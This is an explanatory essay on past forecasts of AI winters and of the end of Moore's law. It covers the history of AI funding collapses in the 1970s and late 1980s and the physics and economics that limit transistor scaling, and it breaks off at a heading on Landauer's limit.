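# Forecasts of an AI winter and of the end of Moore's law, and how they have fared

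## What an AI winter is and what Moore's law says

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall sharply. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. For decades people have forecast that AI winters would return and that Moore's law would end. Many link the two predictions because today's AI systems need vast amounts of computation, which cheaper chips helped make affordable. Both terms are loose, so people can disagree about whether a winter had begun or the law had ended by a given year.

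### Three events under one name

The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses when its autonomous vehicles fail, the Japanese government gives up on its Fifth Generation computer project, every start-up goes under, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. Some colleagues already called this the AI winter, after nuclear winter. McDermott thought this outcome unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, added milder possibilities, such as a shakeout or a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier.

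The definition has hardly changed since. Fortune (2025) used the term for the stage of past hype cycles when enthusiasm and investment faded. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists signs that an outsider could check: research money dries up, grant proposals avoid the word AI, companies shut down pilot projects, and articles appear explaining why the technology failed. *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay from March 2023, defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. In a later reply to readers, the essayist conceded that this may be too inclusive, because investment could halve without much resembling a winter. The choice of measure also affects which past periods count as winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh denies that the 1970s were a winter, because the field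 as a whole grew even though a few elite laboratories suffered.

A capability stall is a marked slowdown in the improvement of the best AI systems, whether or not funding falls. The prediction-market question *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* uses "winter" in this sense. It requires an apparent and deliberate pause of at least 12 months in the growth of capabilities, and has no condition about funding. A stall need not drive investors away. One reader of the 2023 essay argued that businesses adopt AI much more slowly than it improves, so the spread of existing models alone could sustain spending for some time.

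A market correction is a large fall in the prices of AI-related shares or in credit to AI firms. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a draft forecasting question, sets the threshold for a burst bubble at a 30% decline in the relevant shares, and says that the burst may not be clear for another 6 to 12 months. Remmelt and Marcus instead measured a crash by revenue. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, they staked $25,000 against $5,000 on whether there would be a crash by the end of 2026, defined as any two of three outcomes: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which the chip maker Nvidia sold less than $8.5 billion of data-centre products. Remmelt, who bet on the crash, thought it would most plausibly hit investment and leave subscription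 revenue mostly intact, in which case he would lose the bet despite being right about the crash.

The three events can happen in sequence or separately. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing every year. Senator counts the internet among the booms that the technology eventually justified, "although with growing pains".

### The versions of Moore's law

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) for the magazine Electronics. Moore reasoned that a packaged piece of silicon costs about the same whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so past a certain point the share of working chips (the yield) drops enough to raise the cost per component again.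 Moore tracked the number of components that minimized this cost. In 1962 it was about ten, as he recalled in the *1995 SPIE Speech*, and by 1965 it was 50. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he projected that it would keep doing so until 1975, when it would reach 65,000.

If a chip holds N components today and the number doubles every T years, it will hold N × 2^(t/T) after t years. Over ten years, the count grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack writes that the chip Fairchild was preparing in 1965 had about 64 components, and that a memory chip Intel, Moore's next company, was preparing in 1975 had some 32,000. That is nine doublings, one fewer than Moore had forecast.

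Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth in chip complexity into its causes to see whether it could last. Doubling every year, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its cells almost as tightly as possible. He therefore predicted that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. Intel soon dropped the new memory, which made too many errors, but Mack finds that processors have kept to roughly the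 two-year pace since the early 1970s.

In an interview that Intel published in 2005, Moore said "I never said 18 months" and attributed the popular figure to his colleague Dave House. House had reasoned that transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous, so computer performance would double every 18 months.

Mack argues that the law was never one simple concept, and its history supports him. The name has covered a succession of laws, each fitted to the industry of its day. In 1965 integrated circuits still had to compete with parts that workers wired together by hand, and Moore argued from cost. By 1975 they no longer faced that competition, and he argued from manufacturing technique. Engineers then measured progress by memory chips, and later also by microprocessors, which they often judged by speed. Moore presented his main revision as a forecast, before growth had slowed, so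 it looked like foresight rather than a correction. His choice of data also made the law look more continuous. His 1975 graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only chips near the limit of complexity and found none in those years. Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without that explanation, and readers saw an unbroken line.

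Competition partly explains why the pace then held steady for decades. In the 1970s a delay at a few American firms could postpone a whole generation of memory chips. Japanese companies then entered the market, with support from a government research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979. For the 64K memory chip, the American firms tried techniques meant for the following generation and ran into trouble. The Japanese firms upgraded their existing design, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. After that, a company that fell behind the expected pace lost its customers, and one that tried to leap ahead risked losing them too. The industry began to plan around the expected date of each generation, and in 2005 Moore said that his observation had "become a driver of what is going to happen". Such a target can last longer than an ordinary trend, but only while firms find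 it profitable to meet.

### Quantities that can slow separately

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead. The same month Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, suggests that imprecision about the law may be the root of such disagreements. At least five quantities improved together for so long that people came to treat them as one:

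- Transistors per chip, the quantity in the usual statement of the law, rises when transistors shrink and also when chips get bigger. An Intel processor of the mid-1970s covered 20 square millimetres; Apple's M1 Max covers 425.
- Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, so bigger chips do nothing for it. The names of manufacturing generations, or nodes, are a poor guide here, because "3 nanometres" no longer measures any part of the chip.
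- Cost per transistor depends on density and on the price of finished silicon. That price stayed about level for decades, but Mack reports that it rose by about 10% a year in the decade to 2015, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. The cost of each transistor still fell, by some 17% a year. At that rate of inflation it would start to rise once the yearly shrinkage dropped below about 9%.
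- Speed once came free with smaller transistors, under a rule called Dennard scaling that failed around 2005. Transistor counts kept climbing afterwards, and chip makers spent the extra transistors on more processor cores.
- Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of chips buys, adjusted for inflation. It reflects all of the above and the design of the chip as well. The 2023 essay put its doubling time for AI chips at about 2.1 years.

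The last of these matters most for AI, because a developer who can buy more calculation for the same money does not care how many transistors the chip has.

### Why AI came to depend on computing power

Expert systems, the leading AI programs of the 1980s, consisted of rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. Senator recounts that acquiring this knowledge was the main cost. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, learns from examples instead. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training means repeatedly running examples through the network and slightly altering the numbers until its errors shrink. All of this is arithmetic, and developers found that larger networks with more examples made fewer errors, so the amount of arithmetic they could do became a main constraint on progress. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each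 of which is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total FLOP needed to train it, which was on the order of 10^24 for the largest models of 2022. The training compute a company can afford is roughly the money it will spend multiplied by the operations each dollar buys.

### The two chains of argument

Pessimists describe three steps from stalled chip progress to an AI winter. First, chips stop improving, so a dollar no longer buys more computation each year. Second, the gains from scale shrink. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to the compute and data used to train it, imply that each further cut in error takes a multiple of the compute, and without better chips the cost rises by the same multiple. Third, investors, who had paid for continued improvement, stop funding AI.

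The 2023 essay responds to a long Twitter thread in which William Eden made a case of this type. Eden thought that Moore's law looked "weaker and weaker" and that available computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold, too little to reach AI that transforms the economy. He also doubted that AI would be profitable. He argued that systems that are right 99% of the time are of little use in the parts of the economy that create most of the value, and that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a web search. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) leaves chips aside and begins at the second step, with the claim that language models were already reaching a plateau while training costs rose. If that continued, the premise behind trillion-dollar valuations would no longer hold. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, so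 the plateau has not appeared. Chatham House also worried that too few users pay, a concern that does not depend on a plateau.

Optimists have four replies. One is that complementary technologies can take over from smaller transistors, such as specialised chips, arithmetic with fewer digits, better ways of packaging chips together, and more efficient algorithms. Something similar happened when Dennard scaling ended and extra cores made up for part of the loss. Huang, whose company sells the chips, expected the redesign of every layer, from chip to algorithm, to improve language models by another factor of a million in ten years.

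Another reply is that developers can invest more and buy more chips, even if the chips don't improve. The 2023 essay assumed that price-performance doubled every 1.5 to 3.1 years and that spending on training runs doubled every 6 to 10 months, up to a ceiling of $10 billion. Under those assumptions, larger budgets were already increasing training compute more than better chips were. Over two years, budgets multiplied it by between five and sixteen, and chips by about two.

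Optimists also point to talent. Moore said in 2005 that he had several times believed the end of the line had come, but engineers had found a way around the problem. But the number of skilled people does not grow as fast as funding. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank of Yale repeated a DARPA official's complaint that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to use it. He also described corporate AI groups whose members had barely worked in the field.

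The remaining reply is based on feedback loops, in which progress produces the means for more progress. *Moore on Moore* describes a financial loop in the chip industry. Better devices create a bigger market, which pays for more research and better factories, and these lead to still better devices. There may also be a technical loop if AI systems help build their successors and the chips they run on.

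These replies are not equally strong arguments against a winter. Better algorithms and chip designs would still work in a bad market. The argument from investment assumes that investors will stay, which pessimists deny, and the financial loop can reverse once sales disappoint. According to the 2023 essay, a winter by 2030 had a probability of only 5%, and if one came, by far the most likely reason would be that AI had stopped becoming more useful and therefore more profitable.

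## Historical cases: the funding collapses of the 1970s and the late 1980s

Forecasts of a new AI winter rest mainly on two precedents. Sponsors stopped funding parts of the field between 1966 and the mid-1970s, and much more of it from 1987. Both collapses began when sponsors who had paid for quick results did not get them. Chips kept improving at about the pace of Moore's law throughout, so neither followed the kind of hardware stall on which pessimists base their argument.

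### Machine translation, Lighthill and the Pentagon

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, and over the next decade the government spent about $20 million on the technology. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results. The director of the National Science Foundation had requested this, according to the letter that opens ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), and the foundation sponsored the committee together with the Defense Department and the CIA. The committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human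 help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

ALPAC recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it contributed to practical translation, but sponsors withdrew anyway. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, concludes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". The decline may have started earlier. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and expected ALPAC to end work on a subject that had already lost its appeal.

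In Britain the Science Research Council paid for most AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, to survey the field, and he reported in 1973. Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. He opposed funding work to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, which was what Michie and his colleagues cared about. AI research continued at only a few British universities, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

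The decline in American funding was less dramatic than many later accounts suggest. In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or required deliverables. Then Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the amendment to 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. Managers at the agency began to ask for interim reports and tangible results, and AI researchers felt the pressure for years afterwards.

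One DARPA programme, to build systems that understand continuous speech, did end abruptly. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, committed $3 million a year to it for five years and planned to fund five more. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a restricted subject. At the end of the five years, HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to these targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency refused to fund the second five years.

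Accounts differ on how much funding the field as a whole lost in the 1970s. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes major cuts and a winter that lasted until the 1980s. The National Research Council, which interviewed leaders of the main AI centres, found that DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". Interest in AI also grew. Haigh found that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of American computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the winter. Membership costs little and doesn't measure grant funding, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a field in collapse. If a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s had one in American machine translation and probably in British AI, but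 not in AI generally.

### The expert-systems boom

Companies led the boom of the 1980s, and governments soon followed. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement. An expert system kept such rules separate from the program that applied them, so a company could in principle buy the program (a "shell") and add its own rules. Toosi and colleagues report that Mycin, a Stanford system with about 600 rules, diagnosed blood infections as well as specialists did.

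The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders for minicomputers into lists of compatible parts, and its first release had 480 rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's history of the period in Communications of the ACM, repeats DEC's boast that XCON and one related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Toosi and colleagues give $40 million over nearly four years, so the annual figure deserves some caution. By 1985, according to an estimate that Senator uses, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in AI.

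Public money followed, prompted by fear of Japanese competition. Japan had announced a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could converse, translate and reason, with a budget estimated at between $850 million and $1.3 billion. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response and warned that Japan would come to dominate computing as it had televisions and motorcycles. Britain began the £350 million Alvey programme. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, winning over Congress with promises of direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and it also paid for better hardware.

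### What the 1984 panel expected

In this setting, Drew McDermott of Yale described his worst case on a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference. In the transcript that he and colleagues published, Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the inexperienced AI groups at large companies to disappoint. The companies' presidents would then complain about the wasted millions to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the DARPA managers who understood the field. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, summarized Schank's argument and added the last step, that the source of research funding would then dry up. Although Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant," later retellings credit the panel with predicting a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, then to funders, and finally ends serious research.

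John McDermott did not believe an AI winter was coming. He considered four ways AI might fall short of expectations, such as systems that made mistakes or projects that never worked, and argued that in each case customers would become better informed and carry on. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. When an audience member asked about the speech programme DARPA had dropped in the 1970s, Ohlander said the chances of that happening again were "nil".

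### The collapse, 1987 to 1992

The market for AI hardware collapsed first. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Texas Instruments sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language in which most AI researchers wrote their programs. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, so their machines improved faster and cost less. By 1987 these machines ran Lisp well enough that few buyers had a reason to pay for a specialized one. The Lisp-machine industry had been worth about half a billion dollars, and most of it disappeared within a year.

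Expert systems failed more slowly, mostly because of what it cost to keep them running. Companies that bought them to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. DEC, the showcase for the technology, had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. Few other firms could afford that, particularly since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The systems were also brittle: they gave unreliable answers when a case fell outside their rules, and they could not learn. Senator adds that customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their own industry, so empty shells sold badly, and that many systems automated only a small part of a job. Doctors, for example, spend little of the day on diagnosis, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not have saved them much time.

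DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. The agency's work on speech had gone well, but other Strategic Computing projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA's leaders quietly moved the money to high-performance numerical computing. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals.

Haigh's judgment that by the end of the decade the worst case was happening "just as described" is a little generous. Strategic Computing collapsed when predicted, and Texas Instruments lost interest. People also renamed their work, and rule-based programs came back in the 1990s as "business logic". But Japan's government stayed involved three years longer than the scenario predicted, and several start-ups outlived the decade. Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, two of the best-known expert-system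 companies, lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999. Schank's mechanism is also doubtful. Companies were disappointed, but Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to its own failed projects and the federal budget, and does not mention complaints from company presidents.

The panel's forecasting record is mixed. The man who described the winter thought that neither it nor a milder version was likely. Ohlander, who worked for the agency that provided the money, was the most wrong about whether the funding would continue.

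The decline in interest was long and, unlike the earlier one, general. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But the winter may have been largely limited to the United States and Britain. AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

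### Whether slow computers were to blame

Faster computers would have helped the methods that sponsors were funding much less than people hoped. Early AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions. If a program has b options at each step, a plan of d steps can take b^d forms. With ten options, every extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead. If chip speed doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 20 years. Lighthill cited this rapid growth in work, called the combinatorial explosion, in his criticism of the field. Many researchers had assumed that they needed only more speed and memory to go from toy problems to real ones. The theory of computational complexity showed otherwise, and Toosi and colleagues list it among the causes of the first winter.

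Expert systems avoided much of this search by using specialized knowledge, but writing that knowledge down as rules became the bottleneck, and faster machines did not help with that. At the 1984 panel, Chandrasekaran complained about people who thought that 30,000 rules and a faster architecture would be enough. Strategic Computing was in effect a test of that belief, and it went badly. Better chips even did some of the damage, because cheap general-purpose workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines.

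Computing limits held back the methods that eventually worked. In 1984 researchers at IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, using statistics learned from large amounts of text instead of rules of grammar, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s consumers could buy continuous dictation software that ran on a home computer. Neural networks needed even more computing power and data, and took longer to become practical. Cheaper computing in the 1980s would therefore probably have brought the next generation of AI sooner, but it would not have saved the generation that investors had funded.

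AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s even though chips were improving quickly. The two winters therefore don't show what happens to AI when chips stop improving. They are also a limited guide because today's AI depends on computing power far more than expert systems did.

### Research between the booms

Research continued through both periods, often under other names and with funding from other sources. After DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in the 1970s, IBM and others continued the work, and DARPA returned to it in 1984. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a successful dictation program, came out in 1997, about two decades after the cancellation. The National Research Council traces it directly to Carnegie Mellon's work in the cancelled programme.

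Research in the second winter was, if anything, more productive than in the first. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation, which calculates how much each adjustable number in a many-layered neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Two years later Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. In the late 1980s IBM revived machine translation, which ALPAC had discredited, using the same statistical approach it used for speech recognition. Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 these networks went into commercial cheque-reading machines.

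Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for these alternatives, and subtitles his account "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." The idea is attractive but hard to test, since neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s and might have become widely used sooner with more money. Haigh found no sign that established professors left AI in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses, but grants became harder to win, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers had fewer openings.

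Researchers still remembered the collapses two decades later. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) asked whether the field was headed for another and answered, "Not if we take action now." Four years later AlexNet, a neural network that Hinton and two students trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom.

### Then and now

| | 1960s and 1970s | 1980s | 2020s |
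|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of money | Defence agencies, research councils | Governments, large companies, start-up investors | Mainly technology companies and private investors |
| Paying users | Almost none | Firms able to maintain their own rules | 78% of organizations use AI for at least one function |
| Revenue | Negligible | Modest; Lisp machines were worth about $0.5 billion | Tens of billions of dollars a year at the leading developers |
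| Dependence on one method | Strong: search and logic | Strong: hand-written rules | Strong: large neural networks |
| Number of funders | A handful | Several governments, many companies | Very many, though a few firms dominate spending |

The amount of money involved has changed most. Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with corporate investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled, so the real increase is about 80-fold. Today's specialized hardware is also less likely to be displaced by a cheaper general-purpose machine. Manufacturers built Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas AI chips come from some of the richest corporations in the world and work alongside other computing equipment.

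With this many funders, no single official can end the boom as DARPA's managers could end a programme. But private investors watch the same markets and can lose confidence together, so their number gives less protection than it seems to. Dependence on one method also persists. Senator counted one paper with large language models in its title at the AAAI conference in 2022, and 264 in 2025. In 1982, nine titles mentioned experts or expert systems. The conference has grown a great deal since 1982, which explains part of the difference, but growth hardly explains the jump between 2022 and 2025.

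Two cases, one of them disputed, cannot show how often booms end in winters, especially since people study these two because they ended badly. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that most companies now use to store their records, which had their own boom in the same decade. Relational databases also began as a bold and disputed idea, moved from university and industrial laboratories into start-ups, and were heavily promoted. That boom never collapsed, and it produced Oracle. Buyers of databases developed the skills to use them well, which buyers of expert systems mostly failed to do. The comparison suggests that the share of organizations that get back more than they spend on AI matters more today than the 78% that have tried it. Senator cites an MIT project's estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing in 2025, which sounds much like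 the 1980s, although the models have improved considerably since.

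## Physical theory: why transistors cannot shrink forever

Chips kept improving through both past AI winters, so the claim that they will soon stop improving has to rest on physics and engineering. Nobody can build a transistor smaller than an atom, so shrinking must end at some point, but it is much harder to say when. One scaling rule already ended around 2005, and transistor counts kept rising afterwards.

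### Dennard scaling

In a standard transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate switches a current on or off in the silicon beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same factor k and multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

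| Quantity | Reason | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | Design choice | 1/k |
| Voltage (V) | Design choice | 1/k |
| Capacitance (C), the charge stored per volt | Area ÷ insulator thickness | (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k |
| Switching frequency (f) | Less charge to move | k |
| Power per transistor | Proportional to C × V² × f | (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² |
| Area per transistor | Length × width | 1/k² |
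| Power per unit of area | Power ÷ area | 1 |

A typical generation shrank lengths to 0.7 of their previous value, so k was about 1.4. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), area and power per transistor then both halve, and frequency rises by about 40%. The next chip could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run faster without giving off more heat. The 1974 team checked the rule by building transistors with k = 5. After rescaling, the measured currents of the large and small versions were very similar.

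The same paper noted two things that do not scale. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the voltage needed to suppress this leakage depends on temperature, not size. Wires also do not get faster, because a thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its being shorter. Both problems were minor in 1974.

### Why the rule failed

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the voltage drops. At room temperature, the voltage must drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current by a factor of ten, because heat always gives some electrons enough energy to cross the transistor. Lowering the threshold from 400 to 280 millivolts can therefore make the transistor leak up to 100 times as much when it is off. Engineers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold,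 but the transistor would then switch more slowly.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, traced the effect on real processors. Supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell roughly in step with transistor size, and almost stopped falling at the 130-nanometre generation. By the next generation, 90 nanometres, leakage was a significant part of total power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, calculated that cutting voltages further would now increase the power needed for a given performance.

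With V fixed, power per transistor in the table becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so it no longer falls, while area still shrinks by a factor of k². Power per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of k², doubling in each generation. Designers had increased power density further by raising clock frequency about twofold per generation instead of 1.4-fold. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had already risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, so the industry never strictly followed Dennard's rule.

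Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014). The industry had once predicted in its roadmap that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 to 4. Manufacturers instead put several processor cores on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed and use less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues estimated that after two more generations a chip could hold four times as many cores, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power.

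Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split into parts that run at the same time. The work of training a neural network splits unusually well, which is one reason the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI less than it hurt ordinary software.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted. That is plausible for the years before 2005, but since then designers have kept adding transistors by running them more slowly or by leaving part of the chip idle at any moment (dark silicon).

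### Atoms and tunnelling

Electrons can pass through a thin enough barrier, an effect called quantum tunnelling, and the current grows steeply as the barrier gets thinner. The gate's insulating layer reached this limit early. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that it could get no thinner unless a new class of insulators succeeded. Manufacturers did adopt these insulators, which have the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. They also reshaped the transistor into a FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the silicon better. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that 80 billion transistors of the older flat type would leak about 520 watts, and the same number of low-leakage FinFETs about 0.01 watts.

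Gate length is the next dimension to approach a limit. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin cites an estimate that heat alone would randomly switch silicon transistors with gates shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres, and expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. Engineers working on the chip industry's joint roadmap were more pessimistic in 2016 and thought gate control would become too poor below about 12 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. In 2024, however, Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* described a silicon transistor that performed very well with a 6-nanometre gate wrapped around a ribbon of silicon. Intel's researchers thinned the silicon to as little as 1.5 nanometres, but Semiconductor Digest reports that thinning it below 4 nanometres did very little more to control leakage.

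Mass production is harder than building one good transistor. Victor Moroz of the chip-design software company Synopsys, quoted by Lammers, says that fin width varies by about 0.6 nanometres (one standard deviation). A fin narrower than about 3.5 nanometres may collapse, so manufacturers have to aim for at least 5.5. The layers of a ribbon transistor vary by less than 0.2 nanometres, which leaves more room to shrink.

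### Gates, wires and heat

Transistor density depends less on gate length than on gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry, divides the pitch into the gate length and the widths of a metal contact and two insulating spacers. In the "3-nanometre" generation, the pitch is about 48 nanometres. Cutting the gate length from 12 nanometres to 6 would therefore shorten the pitch by only an eighth, unless the contacts and spacers also shrank. Ho and colleagues report that the 2022 roadmap projects the pitch will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

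The wires above the transistors are a bigger problem than they were in 1974. As copper wires become very narrow, electrons scatter off their surfaces, so resistance rises faster than the simple rule predicts. Making a wire thicker or taller lowers its resistance but takes up space or increases its capacitance. Markov concludes that metal wires can be fast or dense, but not both. He reports that 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips of 2014 were repeaters, which only boost signals along the wires.

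Heat limits how much of this hardware can work at once. Silicon has to stay below roughly 100°C, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts over an area of 814 square millimetres, or up to 86 watts per square centimetre. Stacking transistors in layers gets around the limit on gate pitch but makes cooling harder, since more heat has to leave through the same surface. Constantin thought heat might already rule out memory stacks of more than 12 layers.

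### Lithography and the cost of factories

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and light cannot form arbitrarily small spots. The smallest feature is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.4, the limit is about 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used the same light for chip generations down to 14 nanometres, by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right and by printing dense patterns in several passes. Markov gives this as an example of a limit that was broken. The industry has since moved to extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength.

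Constantin cites a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, that lithography would reach its limits around 2029. The roadmap's 2023 edition (IRDS, 2023) forecasts that double exposure and lenses with a larger aperture will support shrinking beyond 2030. Moving to shorter wavelengths would be difficult because X-rays knock electrons loose in the material, which blurs the pattern.

Every such technique costs money, and a leading-edge factory now costs well over $10 billion. Suppose a new generation fits 40% more transistors on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, but makes each wafer 50% more expensive. Each transistor then costs about 7% more. The new generation is physically possible, but buyers who want cheap transistors have no reason to pay for it. Constantin, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the end of falling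 transistor costs to 2011. According to Chris Mack's figures, costs were still falling by 17% a year in the decade to 2015, so this turning point is disputed.

The cost limit, unlike the limit set by the size of atoms, depends on demand. Markov observes that new markets for electronics have repeatedly justified the expense of the next generation of chips, and AI is now such a market. A long slump in AI spending could therefore stop transistors from shrinking before they reach their physical limits.

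### Landauer's limit

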